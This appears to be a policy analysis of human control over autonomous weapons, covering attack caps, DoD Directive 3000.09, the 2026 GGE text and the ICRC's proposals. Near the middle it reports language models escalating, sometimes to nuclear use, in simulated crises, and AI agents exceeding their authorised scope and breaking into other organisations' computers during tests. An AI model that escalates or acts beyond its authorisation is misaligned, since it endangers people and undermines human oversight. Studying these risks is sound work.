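| Arrangement | Total attacks | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 weapons, supervisor stops them after 30 minutes | 100 | 50 |
| 100 weapons, no supervisor, 3 hours of fuel | 600 | 300 |
| 100 weapons, no supervisor, automatic shutdown after 15 minutes | 50 | 25 |
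| 100 weapons, no supervisor, one attack each | 100 | 50 |
| 20 weapons, no supervisor, one attack each | 20 | 10 |

Here, a cap of one attack per weapon limits wrong attacks as much as a supervisor who reacts within half an hour. The cap limits them more if the fault also makes the weapons attack faster, which is plausible when the software mistakes ordinary objects for targets. At ten attacks an hour each, the weapons would make 500 attacks in the 30 minutes before the supervisor reacted, about 250 of them wrong. The cap would allow only 100 attacks.

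A limit on area reduces the number of things the weapons can hit by mistake. If the permitted stretch of sea contains only four non-target ships, the weapons can hit at most four of them by mistake, however badly the software fails. But an enemy who fakes satellite-navigation signals may lead the weapons outside the area, so the limits should not depend on the same software or sensors that might have failed. A fixed supply of ammunition, or a separate timer that cuts the power, works whatever the targeting program does.

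The limits in the table cap the number of attacks but not the severity of each one, so a single missile fired at an airliner would be within all of them. They also apply to only one launch at a time. A commander who launches a second batch before looking at what the first one hit can repeat the whole error, so a cap on numbers needs a duty to check the results before the next launch.

Jamming can cut off a weapon's human supervisor without anyone deciding to remove them. Scharre calls a weapon "fail-safe" if, after losing its radio link, it attacks only targets that people have already authorised. A "fail-dangerous" weapon may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may go on choosing new targets. Clauses on deactivation, including the GGE's, need to account for these differences, because jamming the link leaves a fail-deadly weapon with no person on the loop.

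### What a good safety record can prove

Automatic guns have defended ships for decades, and their supporters can fairly point out that the predicted catastrophe has not happened. By Scharre's count, at least 30 countries have defences with a mode that fires without waiting for approval. He accepts that they need it, since a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm a crew who had to approve every shot. But armed forces use these weapons narrowly, to protect ships, bases and vehicles that have people in them. The weapons fire at objects rather than people, and a crew can disable them by hand. Their record is good evidence about the risk from weapons used in the same way, but poor evidence about the risk from a swarm of drones far from its operators.

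Supervised weapons also make mistakes, as when Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 with crews at the controls. A weapon with a person in the loop could make more mistakes overall than an autonomous one and still be less likely to make fifty in a row. Which weapon is safer then depends on whether a government cares more about the total number of wrong attacks or about how many could happen in a single day.

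If a weapon has made *n* independent attacks without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that fewer than one attack in 10,000 goes wrong would therefore take about 30,000 attacks without an error, under conditions like those of a real war. Those conditions will change as the enemy looks for new ways to fool the weapon. Even one error in 10,000 may be too many. Scharre points out that a major campaign can involve millions of possible encounters with friendly forces, so that rate could produce hundreds of attacks on one's own side.

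Organisations can also misjudge small risks badly. After the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. NASA lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests the engineers were closer to the truth.

Strict discipline does help prevent accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a safety programme covering design, materials and testing. By 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under that programme. Scharre doubts that many countries and branches of the armed forces could hold all their autonomous weapons to such a standard. I would not argue for higher or lower odds of losing control, because no one has the data for a reliable overall probability.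 A drafter can, however, calculate and cap the number of attacks a launch permits.

### When both sides use machines

A fault can do more harm if the other side's machines react to it. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the fear of "flash wars", in which automated forces escalate a clash faster than leaders can follow. According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans about "hyperwar". CNAS warns that people could lose control over both escalation and the ending of a war. The danger can begin before any fighting. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, but a reusable armed drone can patrol during a crisis, and its software may then in effect determine whether hostilities begin.

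In a well-documented case from finance, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of a trading program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial regulator, reports that in July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that signalled to this function that an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

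When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, staff had received 97 automatic emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. A monitoring screen let senior staff see the unwanted shares piling up but could not block new orders. The account holding the shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that would stop the trading. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then developed the same fault.

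The supervisors were present, had warning signs in front of them and made matters worse. An automatic cap on the firm's total position could have limited the loss even if nobody understood the cause. This is a strong argument for automatic caps, but the case is an imperfect guide to war because Knight's program was not fighting a rival's. A closer parallel is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes as trading programs reacted to one another, though its causes remain in dispute. Missiles and drones are also slower than electronic orders, and they run out. But exchanges can halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, as they did more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015, while Scharre notes that nobody can call a time-out in a war.

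Wargames come closer to the military problem. RAND, an American research institute, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies had many autonomous systems. According to an account by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, American and Japanese ships exercised near the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China's AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When the blockade failed, China tried to keep Japanese merchant ships in port and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first loss of life, and China replied with a large missile attack on their fleets.

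RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves suggests that misunderstanding mattered at least as much. The autonomous missile defences did not start the fighting. Attacking the uncrewed ship and aircraft seemed low-stakes, and the American and Japanese players then chose to sink a crewed submarine. This was only one game, and other players might have behaved differently. The Americans and Japanese, who kept more decisions with people, escalated less but lost the initiative to China, which is the game's least comfortable result for advocates of human control.

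Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a later exercise by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, in which both sides had large uncrewed fleets in a South China Sea crisis set six years in the future. The expert players concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed vehicles even if China refused to. Predictable behaviour by one side removes one source of confusion, though it cannot prevent every collision.

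Since 2024 researchers have also let language models play the leaders. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had copies of a model run eight fictional countries for 14 turns, with 27 possible actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models in three scenarios. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models often chose as the experts did, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their choices.

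Newer models still give cause for concern. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three of them against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to give way.

These games are weak evidence about the software inside a loitering munition, which recognises targets and does not conduct diplomacy. Their results also depend on the choices and instructions the researchers wrote. The games are more relevant to decision-support systems that advise commanders in a crisis, where the human check may be someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Outside simulations, AI agents have gone beyond their authorised scope and broken into other organisations' computers during tests, according to 2026 disclosures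 by both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### China's five conditions

Loss of control is central to China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a proposal made to the GGE in August 2022. The paper divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without human intervention or control throughout its task, and cannot be stopped once started. It also kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that expand its abilities beyond human expectations. The proposed ban covers weapons with all five characteristics.

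Scharre says that to control a weapon effectively, a user must be able to predict what it will do and correct it. Two of these conditions interfere with those abilities, since a weapon that evolves in use is harder to predict and one that cannot be stopped cannot be corrected. But a ban that applies only to weapons meeting all five conditions would cover very few weapons.

| Condition | Anti-personnel mine | Harpy | Drone that hunts people | Phalanx in automatic mode |
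|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the task | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes, after launch | No, crew supervise |
| Impossible to stop | Usually | Possibly | Depends on the design | No |
| Kills regardless of target | Yes | No, seeks listed radars | No, seeks a target profile | No |
| Evolves beyond expectations | No | No | Only if it keeps learning in use | No |

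The mine comes closest to meeting the ban's conditions, but it falls outside the ban because it does not learn. The drone falls outside because it has a target profile, however crude. A weapon that met every condition would be of little use to an army, since it would attack the army's own soldiers as readily as the enemy's. If a maker did build one, they could exempt it by adding a stop command or freezing its software before launch.

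Researchers quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, call the ban's threshold "extremely high". The Chinese delegates they interviewed did not consider it narrow, because they expected rapid technical progress to soon produce weapons with no human oversight. The delegates may be right about oversight, but the ban would apply only to weapons that also kill indiscriminately and evolve. Seven European states proposed a simpler test the same year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. They would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

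China's categories of acceptable and unacceptable weapons also leave a gap. An acceptable weapon must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. A Harpy that its crew cannot recall fails that test, but it is not unacceptable either, because it neither kills indiscriminately nor evolves. To guard against loss of control, a drafter could make either of China's two relevant conditions enough to prohibit a weapon. A weapon would then be prohibited if it changes its own targeting behaviour after testing, or if neither a person nor a preset limit can end its attacks in time.

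## Reading the rules that already exist

As of December 2026, no treaty requires a person to approve, or even watch, each attack by an autonomous weapon. International humanitarian law applies to these weapons as to all others, but states did not write its treaties with them in mind. The texts that address them are an internal policy of the US Department of Defense, a set of non-binding elements that the GGE adopted in September, and other governments' policy statements. Drafters will borrow from these texts, but several of the best-known phrases require less of a person than they seem to.

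### Directive 3000.09

The current version of the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the department's offices and forces but not the CIA or any ally, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

Its central clause requires makers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government called the word flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. The US also counts decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon as human judgement, so a crew that thinks carefully before launching a Harpy can satisfy the clause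 without choosing the radar it hits.

Another clause requires the weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. This comes closer to setting limits in advance, but the directive sets no maximum time or area. According to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must do so "with appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

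The directive is also meant to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. The 2012 definition of the term, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. This is broader than loss of control because it includes a single wrong strike that nobody had a chance to stop.

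The main safeguard is a review by senior officials, once before formal development begins and again before the weapon enters service. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgement. Four classes of weapon are exempt:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
2. Weapons that an operator supervises and that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they target objects and not people.
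3. Supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting objects.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, for example by jamming them.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

Phalanx fits the second exemption, so a new gun of that type would not need senior review. An American Harpy or a drone that hunts people would need both reviews, and the officials could approve either weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive never requires a person in the loop and doesn't always require one on the loop. An operator's supervision matters mainly because it helps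 a weapon qualify for an exemption.

The 2023 revision did not change this. It grew from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to oversee the process, but it set no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. The review is valuable because it makes identifiable senior people answer for a weapon before anyone can use it. But it happens inside the department, so outsiders can't readily find out what the officials have accepted as "appropriate".

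The directive governs weapons, so it also leaves out most decision-support systems. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* cites a Washington Post report that the US military used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. The senior review does not cover the chatbot, even though the chatbot's suggestions may shape far more attacks than a loitering munition carries out.

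### The 2026 targeting doctrine and the overdue update

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose and approve targets. It did not announce it publicly, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new edition and described it in June, in an article carried by NDTV.

The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future of targeting envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

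In reply, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future, so the reply does not contradict the doctrine. But the assurance of a human in the loop covers only "critical" decisions, and the department decides which ones those are. The statement about selecting and striking targets covers only AI, and Phalanx has selected and engaged targets for decades without AI. Someone who "initiates" an action also does not have to approve an attack, as when a crew launches a Harpy without approving any particular strike.

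The doctrine itself warns forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for the effects of attacks in their area and for compliance with the law of war. It also recognises that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It says the department needs "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for these dilemmas, but it does not supply those guidelines.

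On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. The stated aims are to keep up with AI's capabilities and to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Under another passage, commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for meeting their obligations on civil liberties and privacy. The clause ordering the update does not mention human judgement, so the directive's existing wording on it could be kept or removed.

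The 90 days ended on 3 September. IANS reported that the revised directive had not been released by late September, and there was still no public sign of it in early December. The department may have finished an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the one to cite, with a note that a replacement is due.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should count software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring some decision-support systems under the directive and close the gap that leaves out the Iran chatbot, but it could also overload the senior review with software that changes every few weeks. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) proposes updating the existing definitions instead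 of replacing them.

Meanwhile the department is building an organisation to use more of these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still only a proposal. The president can create it under existing law but must notify Congress, and the Senate must confirm its commander. Hegseth's plan for special budget and buying powers may need new legislation, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

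*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the command's timetable, set in a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones Vincent lists cover guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, talks with Congress and the commander's nomination. None sets rules for human control, so the command could start work before the department has settled which decisions its operators must make themselves.

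### What the GGE's December draft required of people

The CCW GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 gives a good idea of how much negotiators were then prepared to require. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. States "should" ensure it through five measures:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
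- The people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

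A state could take all five measures with nobody watching the attack, because the fourth joins its requirements with "and/or". A Harpy that its crew cannot recall still satisfies that measure if it destroys itself when its search time runs out. If the draft had used "and", people would have needed a way to stop the weapon, which would have kept someone on the loop. The second measure lists the right kinds of limit, including a cap on the number of attacks, but gives no figures.

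The draft prohibits the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit in an attack as the law requires. These prohibitions mostly restate existing law. The measures that would have added something new about the person's role are worded with "should", which creates no obligation even in a binding treaty.

The draft also requires little to ensure that the person makes a real decision. Under the draft, states should provide training and understandable interfaces, and should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". It doesn't set a minimum time for a decision or require a test of whether operators catch mistakes.

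### What the September text lost

The GGE's Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, made some of the cuts himself before the last night of talks. He explained them to delegates on 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting. He removed a paragraph that in December had told states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected its "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations states already have. He suggested the matter could return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

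A smaller change affects operators more directly. The December draft would have required states to ensure that the people concerned understand a weapon's capabilities and limits. The Chair said that understanding is difficult to ensure, so he reworded the clause to require that the weapon *can* be understood. He is right that no government can guarantee an operator's understanding, but a government can test operators and refuse to certify those who fail. The new wording doesn't push governments to do this, and a weapon with a clear manual could comply even if no operator had read it.

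The largest cuts came on the final day. US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers outside the room, according to the Washington Post's account in IANS. Human Rights Watch also names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The table compares the December draft with what participants and observers said about the later texts. Paragraph numbers shifted between drafts, so anyone quoting the final report (listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) should check them.

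| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | What changed by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The person's role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", which people exercise "directly or indirectly", in Italy's description |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular IHL | Only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
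| Design and development | States must apply the rules here as well as in use | References removed |
| Making or transferring weapons nobody can use lawfully | States shall refrain | Removed by the Chair |
| Permitted targets | Military objects only | Already missing from the July draft, according to the ICRC |
| A weapon changing its own mission parameters | Only with human intervention | Among the elements France called absent or in need of more work |
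| Modified weapons | States should review significant changes | No consensus, according to the United States |

Some of the language removed in September had been added only that year. The words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" were not in the December draft, appeared in the July 2026 draft, and are missing from the final text. According to the Post, a clause requiring people to review targets identified by AI before an attack was also removed. The December draft had only a general requirement that a human assess the legal obligations. So compared with December, the final text lost less on these two points than the headlines suggested, but supporters of human control did lose a requirement for target review that they had nearly won.

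Neither the US State Department nor the Russian foreign ministry answered the Post's questions, so their reasons for particular deletions are not on the public record. However, the Chair reported that some delegations objected to one paragraph because they thought it used terms that are not agreed in IHL and that states interpret differently. He did not list the terms, but the most likely ones are predictability and reliability. The objection is reasonable, since a weapon can be reliable in a test and fail in the rain, and a court would need to know which result counts. The drafters could have answered it by defining the terms, for example as a maximum error rate under stated conditions.

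The removal of the clause on mission parameters may matter most for loss of control, because the clause would have discouraged weapons that widen their own search area or add new kinds of target after launch. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate was still interpreting a clause on mission parameters on the last afternoon, which suggests that any change to it came late.

The new wording on the person's role is also looser. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred "human judgment and control" but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Italy's phrase "directly or indirectly" matters more, because a commander who sets a Harpy's search area and signal library before launch exercises indirect control. The text therefore allows a weapon with nobody in or on the loop.

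### A mandate to "elaborate"

The September report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that wanted to start negotiating a treaty, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on rules in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. But such resolutions are not binding, and the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block negotiations there despite the vote.

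Russia delayed the start of the conference by objecting to the role of observers such as the European Union and civil society groups. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening treaty negotiations. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a weaker compromise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reported in an article carried by WFTV.

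Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international ‘killer robots’ pact* reports that the agreement avoids the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, as the conference's president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, told reporters. Over the two years, a group of governmental experts will develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. It could be a binding protocol or a declaration that no court could enforce, Anews reports. Thoni said the work would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can regulate, so the new group may keep the two-part structure of the September text.

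The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both are fair, because states had never before agreed in the CCW to produce an instrument on these weapons, but any state can still block the draft in 2028.

### Where governments stand

The United States is willing to discuss detail but opposes binding rules. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate praised the agreed characterisation and the paragraphs on control and human judgement, then asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical issues and voluntary exchanges of national practice, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By November the United States was proposing five years of work on non-binding guidelines,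 according to NPR reporting relayed by IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Its case has some force, because a treaty that misdescribes the technology could be hard to amend, but five years is harder to defend. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian.

Russia repeated at the September meeting that existing law is enough and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepts that human control matters for complying with the law, but wants each state to choose the form that control takes. But if every state may choose, an inspector has nothing to check under a phrase like "human control".

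China stands between these two and the treaty's supporters. Its delegate welcomed the September report, supported further rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. RBC-Ukraine lists China among the states that backed or were ready to back a new protocol, though China had abstained in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, calls this "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China can support a protocol with little restriction on its own forces if the protocol adopts China's five conditions for an unacceptable weapon, because few weapons would meet them.

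Türkiye, a large maker of armed drones, joined the September consensus but recorded detailed reservations. It has not ratified the First Additional Protocol, so it understands every "must" in the report as applying to each state only as far as existing law binds that state. It does not read the references to control as a new legal standard or as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument, and any requirement to share source code or training data. The statement is useful to drafters because it shows how a government can accept the words "control and human judgment" without changing anything it does.

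The seven states that proposed negotiations wanted to agree a treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine. Austria had argued in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding disputes, and that different national approaches could undermine the law. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained in November that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Their strategy is weak because a treaty negotiated in the CCW needs Russia's agreement, so it will probably contain little that Russia dislikes. They could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but India, South Korea and South Africa have warned against splitting the work between forums.

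Reports disagree about whether France and Germany want binding rules. NPR counted both among at least 50 states seeking a strict timetable for such rules, while RBC-Ukraine lists them, along with Britain, Japan and South Korea, as preferring a non-binding agreement. France's own statement in September falls between the two. France said it would accept a mandate to negotiate "a future instrument", but did not say that the instrument must be binding, and it offered to work with others on a mandate that could win consensus.

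Britain's published policy since 2022 has been that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" are unacceptable. That involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its parameters beforehand, so the British standard, like the American one, doesn't require a person in the loop. In a September statement, the British delegate welcomed the GGE's report and called for a new mandate with broad support, but neither repeated nor withdrew the 2022 standard.

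### The Red Cross's two clauses

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that goes beyond existing law. In its August 2026 working paper, it endorsed the July draft as a basis for negotiations and proposed two additions.

The first, numbered 35 *bis*, prohibits developing or using autonomous weapons that target people. It covers weapons designed or used so that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" triggers them, and weapons whose target profile "otherwise represents" people. The first phrase closely follows the 1997 mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, which gives lawyers a precedent. The second phrase would probably also cover profiles based on what people carry or wear, though a drafter could say so explicitly.

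The ICRC cites the risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also cites a concern that a rule limited to war would miss, which is that police and border forces may acquire the same weapons. Human rights law lets these agencies use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a sensor that matches a body shape cannot establish either condition. The final report narrowed its scope to IHL, which makes this problem harder to address.

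The second addition, numbered 36(b) *bis*, would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians. An autonomous weapon launched while the soldiers were aboard might find the bus an hour later, after civilians have replaced them. A tank doesn't change status in this way, so the launch crew's judgement is more likely to still be right when the weapon strikes.

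The two clauses and the existing texts treat the same three weapons differently:

| Text | Legal force | Phalanx against missiles | Harpy against military radars | Drone that hunts people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Internal US policy | Permitted, exempt from senior review | Permitted after senior review | Permitted after senior review |
| GGE report (2026) | None | Permitted if IHL is met | Permitted if IHL is met | No specific ban |
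| ICRC's two clauses | Proposal | Permitted | Permitted | Prohibited |

The ICRC's approach would not put a person in the loop for Phalanx or Harpy. It would rule out the attacks in which human judgement matters most and limit the rest to targets that people can judge beforehand. Restricting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature does not address what is near them, so the approach would still need limits on area and duration.

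### Nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to insist on a human decision for nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification, but it committed two rival powers to the same principle.

The Lima formula is narrower than the commitment in the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which was to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. If software wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president orders a launch in response, the Lima formula is satisfied because a person made the decision. Because the 2022 wording covers "informing" the decision, it would also require a person in the loop at the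 warning stage, where Petrov doubted his computer.

The Lima statement does not cover conventional weapons, and no equally firm statement on them has followed. According to RBC-Ukraine, the United States told the Geneva conference in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met around that month's Asia-Pacific summit. The account is American, and the United States continued to oppose a binding treaty.

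## Choosing between approval, a veto and limits set in advance

The official texts mostly leave open whether a person must approve an attack, watch it or only set its limits beforehand, so anyone drafting a rule has to choose. An approval rule requires a person to authorize an attack before it happens, which is called having a human "in the loop". A veto rule has a person watch the attack with the power to stop it, which is called having a human "on the loop". Under a rule of limits set in advance, people fix the target type, area, duration and number of attacks before activation, and nobody has to approve or watch the attacks after that.

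The three forms differ most when the person does not respond, perhaps because the enemy is jamming the link or a dozen alerts have arrived at once.

| | Approval of each attack | Veto during the attack | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Carries a picture to the operator and an answer back before the attack | Works without a break until impact, with little delay | None after launch |
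| Crew | Grows with the number of attacks | Grows with the number of weapons to watch | Planners and intelligence staff before launch |
| Time | Enough to judge the target | Enough to notice a mistake, judge it and stop the weapon | All of it before launch |
| If nobody responds | No attack | Attack goes ahead | Attack goes ahead within the limits |

### What speaks for each form, and how it fails

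Requiring approval lets a person look at the particular target shortly before the strike, when a surrender or a school bus might be visible. If the communications link breaks, the attack does not go ahead, so the failure does not endanger bystanders. But approval can mean very little. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint project of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) distinguish between an operator who deliberates about a target before any attack, one who chooses from the software's list, and one who approves a target that the software has selected. They argue that the last two arrangements are in effect autonomous weapons if the operator accepts the software's result without scrutiny. Delay is another weakness, since a truck driving at 15 metres a second is 150 metres from where a ten-second-old picture shows it.

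A veto suits attacks that happen too fast for separate approvals, and it lets one person stop a whole salvo with one switch. But if the supervisor doesn't intervene, the attack continues, whether they agree with it, haven't noticed a problem or have lost their link to the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want supervision backed by other safeguards, such as an automatic fail-safe or several people with separate jobs. One person might watch the targets, another the surroundings and a third the machine.

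Limits set in advance work at any speed and under any jamming, and an inspector can read them before launch. They fail when conditions change after launch, or when the people who set them knew too little about the area. They can also be so wide that they restrain nothing. A drafter should require them even where a person approves or can veto an attack, since they still hold when that person makes a mistake.

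### How much time there is

Speed is the usual reason for giving up approval. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that a ship's radar first sees at 15 kilometres arrives in 50 seconds, but the crew cannot spend all of that deciding. Suppose the gun must open fire while the missile is still 1,500 metres away, the radar needs 10 seconds to establish what it is seeing, and the gun needs 5 seconds to carry out an order. The time left for a decision is:

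(distance first seen − distance at which the gun must fire) ÷ speed − time to detect − time to act

For this missile, that is (15,000 − 1,500) ÷ 300 − 10 − 5 = 30 seconds. The table uses the same illustrative assumptions for different attacks.

| Attack | Time to impact | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One missile at 300 m/s, first seen at 15 km | 50 s | 30 s |
| Four such missiles together, one officer | 50 s | 7.5 s each |
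| One missile at 300 m/s, hidden by the horizon until 6 km | 20 s | None |
| One missile at 900 m/s, first seen at 15 km | 17 s | None |

Half a minute is enough time to approve fire at a single missile, so the case for automatic mode depends on salvos, low flight and higher speeds. In the last two rows a veto is no better than approval, because the crew have no time to judge the first burst and can only stop later ones. The restraint has to come from limits on what the gun may shoot at and when. For large missile attacks on ships, Boulanin and colleagues likewise want stricter control of the weapon's settings and surroundings to make up for weak human supervision.

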